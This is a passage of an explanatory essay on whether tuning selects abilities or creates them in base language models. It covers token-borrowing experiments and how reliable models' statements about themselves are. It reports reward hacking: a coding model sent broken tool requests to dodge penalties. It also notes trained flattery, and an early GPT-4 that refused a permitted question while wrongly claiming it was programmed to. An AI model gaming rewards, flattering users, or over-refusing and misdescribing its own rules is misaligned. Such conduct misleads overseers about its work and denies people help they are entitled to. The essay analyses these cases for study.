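The researchers had more success when they let the base model write most of the answer and took a few tokens from the trained one. At every position, they compared the two models' first choices. The base model wrote the next token unless these differed, in which case the program inserted the trained model's choice. The choices differed at about 4% of positions.

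| Who writes the answer | Problems solved on one attempt | Share of the gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0 |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| Base model, using its own first choice where the models differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The third of these methods also begins with "Alright". Starting with that word alone recovered about a third of the gain, presumably because it tends to introduce careful working in the base model's training text. But more of the gain came from choices later in the answer, and simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" didn't reproduce it.

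The mixed method also kept much of the base model's variety. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The trained model therefore lost more variety than was necessary for its accuracy.

Each borrowed token changes everything the base model writes after it, and the method has to consult the trained model at every position to know where to intervene, so the 96% figure does not mean that the base model was 96% of the way there. The base model could carry out the reasoning once the borrowed tokens had set the direction. Whether it already had the ability depends partly on what counts as an ability. These results come from one small model on competition maths, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. The researchers repeated the borrowing test on MATH-500 with two other pairs of models and again recovered most of the gain.

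### Selection and creation

These findings support two broader accounts of what tuning does. One is the selection account, which holds that the base model already contains the chatbot's knowledge, skills and manner, along with many others, and that tuning makes the model use the chatbot's. Lin and colleagues defend a version called the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that tuning mainly teaches a model an assistant's language style. The survey describes a corresponding view of reasoning, which holds that every correct line of reasoning is already latent in the base model and that training makes the model choose it more reliably.

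On the creation account, training produces abilities that the base model lacked. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* takes this position, as does *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), which says that some reasoning behaviours appear to be built "from scratch". On a stronger version of the account, training can also give the model new aims.

The formula for the ideal policy does not settle the matter in favour of selection. Under the formula, an answer with zero probability in the reference model stays at zero, but a language model assigns every possible text some probability, however small, including proofs that nobody has found yet. The base model "contains" everything in that sense, but we learn nothing about its abilities from this. It is more useful to ask how often the base model would produce a given answer, and with how much help.

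By this standard, selection explains manner and knowledge well. With a short prompt, base models performed as well as some tuned ones, and starting their replies with an apology was enough to make them refuse. GPT-4's exam results hardly changed with tuning. InstructGPT's ability to follow instructions in French also supports selection. Its tuning data contained too little French to teach the skill, so tuning must have used a link between the languages that the base model already had.

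The case that reinforcement learning creates new abilities is stronger for long reasoning problems, where the base model may succeed so rarely that no realistic number of attempts would include a success. Studies of the models' internals have reached different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tracked features, which are patterns of activity in the network, and scored how closely each was connected to reasoning. Thirteen features had scores near zero in the first checkpoints and clearly positive scores by the end of training. Others existed from the start and only became stronger. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models represent errors in arithmetic and found that reinforcement learning changed the probabilities of the final output but didn't reshape these representations.

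Both results can be true because they concern different parts of the network's activity. A feature that begins to matter during training may also be a new combination of older features, new in the same sense as a 20-step solution. The two accounts would then differ mainly in whether such a combination counts as a creation.

The evidence about aims is weaker. Flattery is consistent with training selecting a behaviour the base model already had, since the pretraining text contains plenty of it and the judges rewarded it. Cursor's coding model is harder to explain this way. It learned to avoid negative rewards by sending broken requests to its tools when it was likely to fail. Any model sometimes writes a broken request by accident, but doing so on the tasks where it avoids a penalty is a pattern that depends on Cursor's reward and is unlikely to come from web text. This shows that training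 can create a new strategy, but not that the model wants anything, since the same behaviour would result if training had only made certain outputs more probable in certain situations.

### What a chatbot says about itself

Tuning also changes how a model describes itself. A base model can continue a story about a frightened robot with "I am afraid of being switched off", and a technical manual with a statement that the software has no feelings. Neither sentence is about the network that produced it. Tuning teaches the model to speak as a particular assistant, and judges reward some descriptions of that assistant more than others. DeepMind's rules for Sparrow, for example, barred it from claiming to have feelings.

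An early version of GPT-4 gave an unreliable description of itself. When a user asked where to find cheap cigarettes, it replied that it was "programmed to not provide information" of that kind. OpenAI's rules allowed the question, and the model answered it after further training. The earlier reply sounded like a report of a rule, but it was part of a style of refusal that the model had learned and applied too widely.

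Statements about feelings have the same problem, and a short calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has feelings, and the system then says that it has none. If a system with feelings would say this 30% of the time and a system without them 60% of the time, the statement should lower the estimate to about 5%. But if training has made the system say it 99% of the time in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. In general, the odds change by the ratio

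$$\frac{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{feelings})}{P(\text{statement} \mid \text{no feelings})}$$

and training that fixes the statement in advance pushes this ratio towards 1.

The same argument applies to a model that claims to have feelings after judges rewarded warm, personal answers. It also gives no reason to treat a trained denial as a sign that the model is hiding something. Looking at the base model's answers instead doesn't help, because it learned to write about feelings from people who have them.

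Training can make a statement less informative without targeting it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it. The answer is equally likely to be right in both cases, so the extra confidence comes from the format of the conversation. Researchers could detect this because they can check a model's stated confidence against an answer key, which they don't have for statements about feelings.
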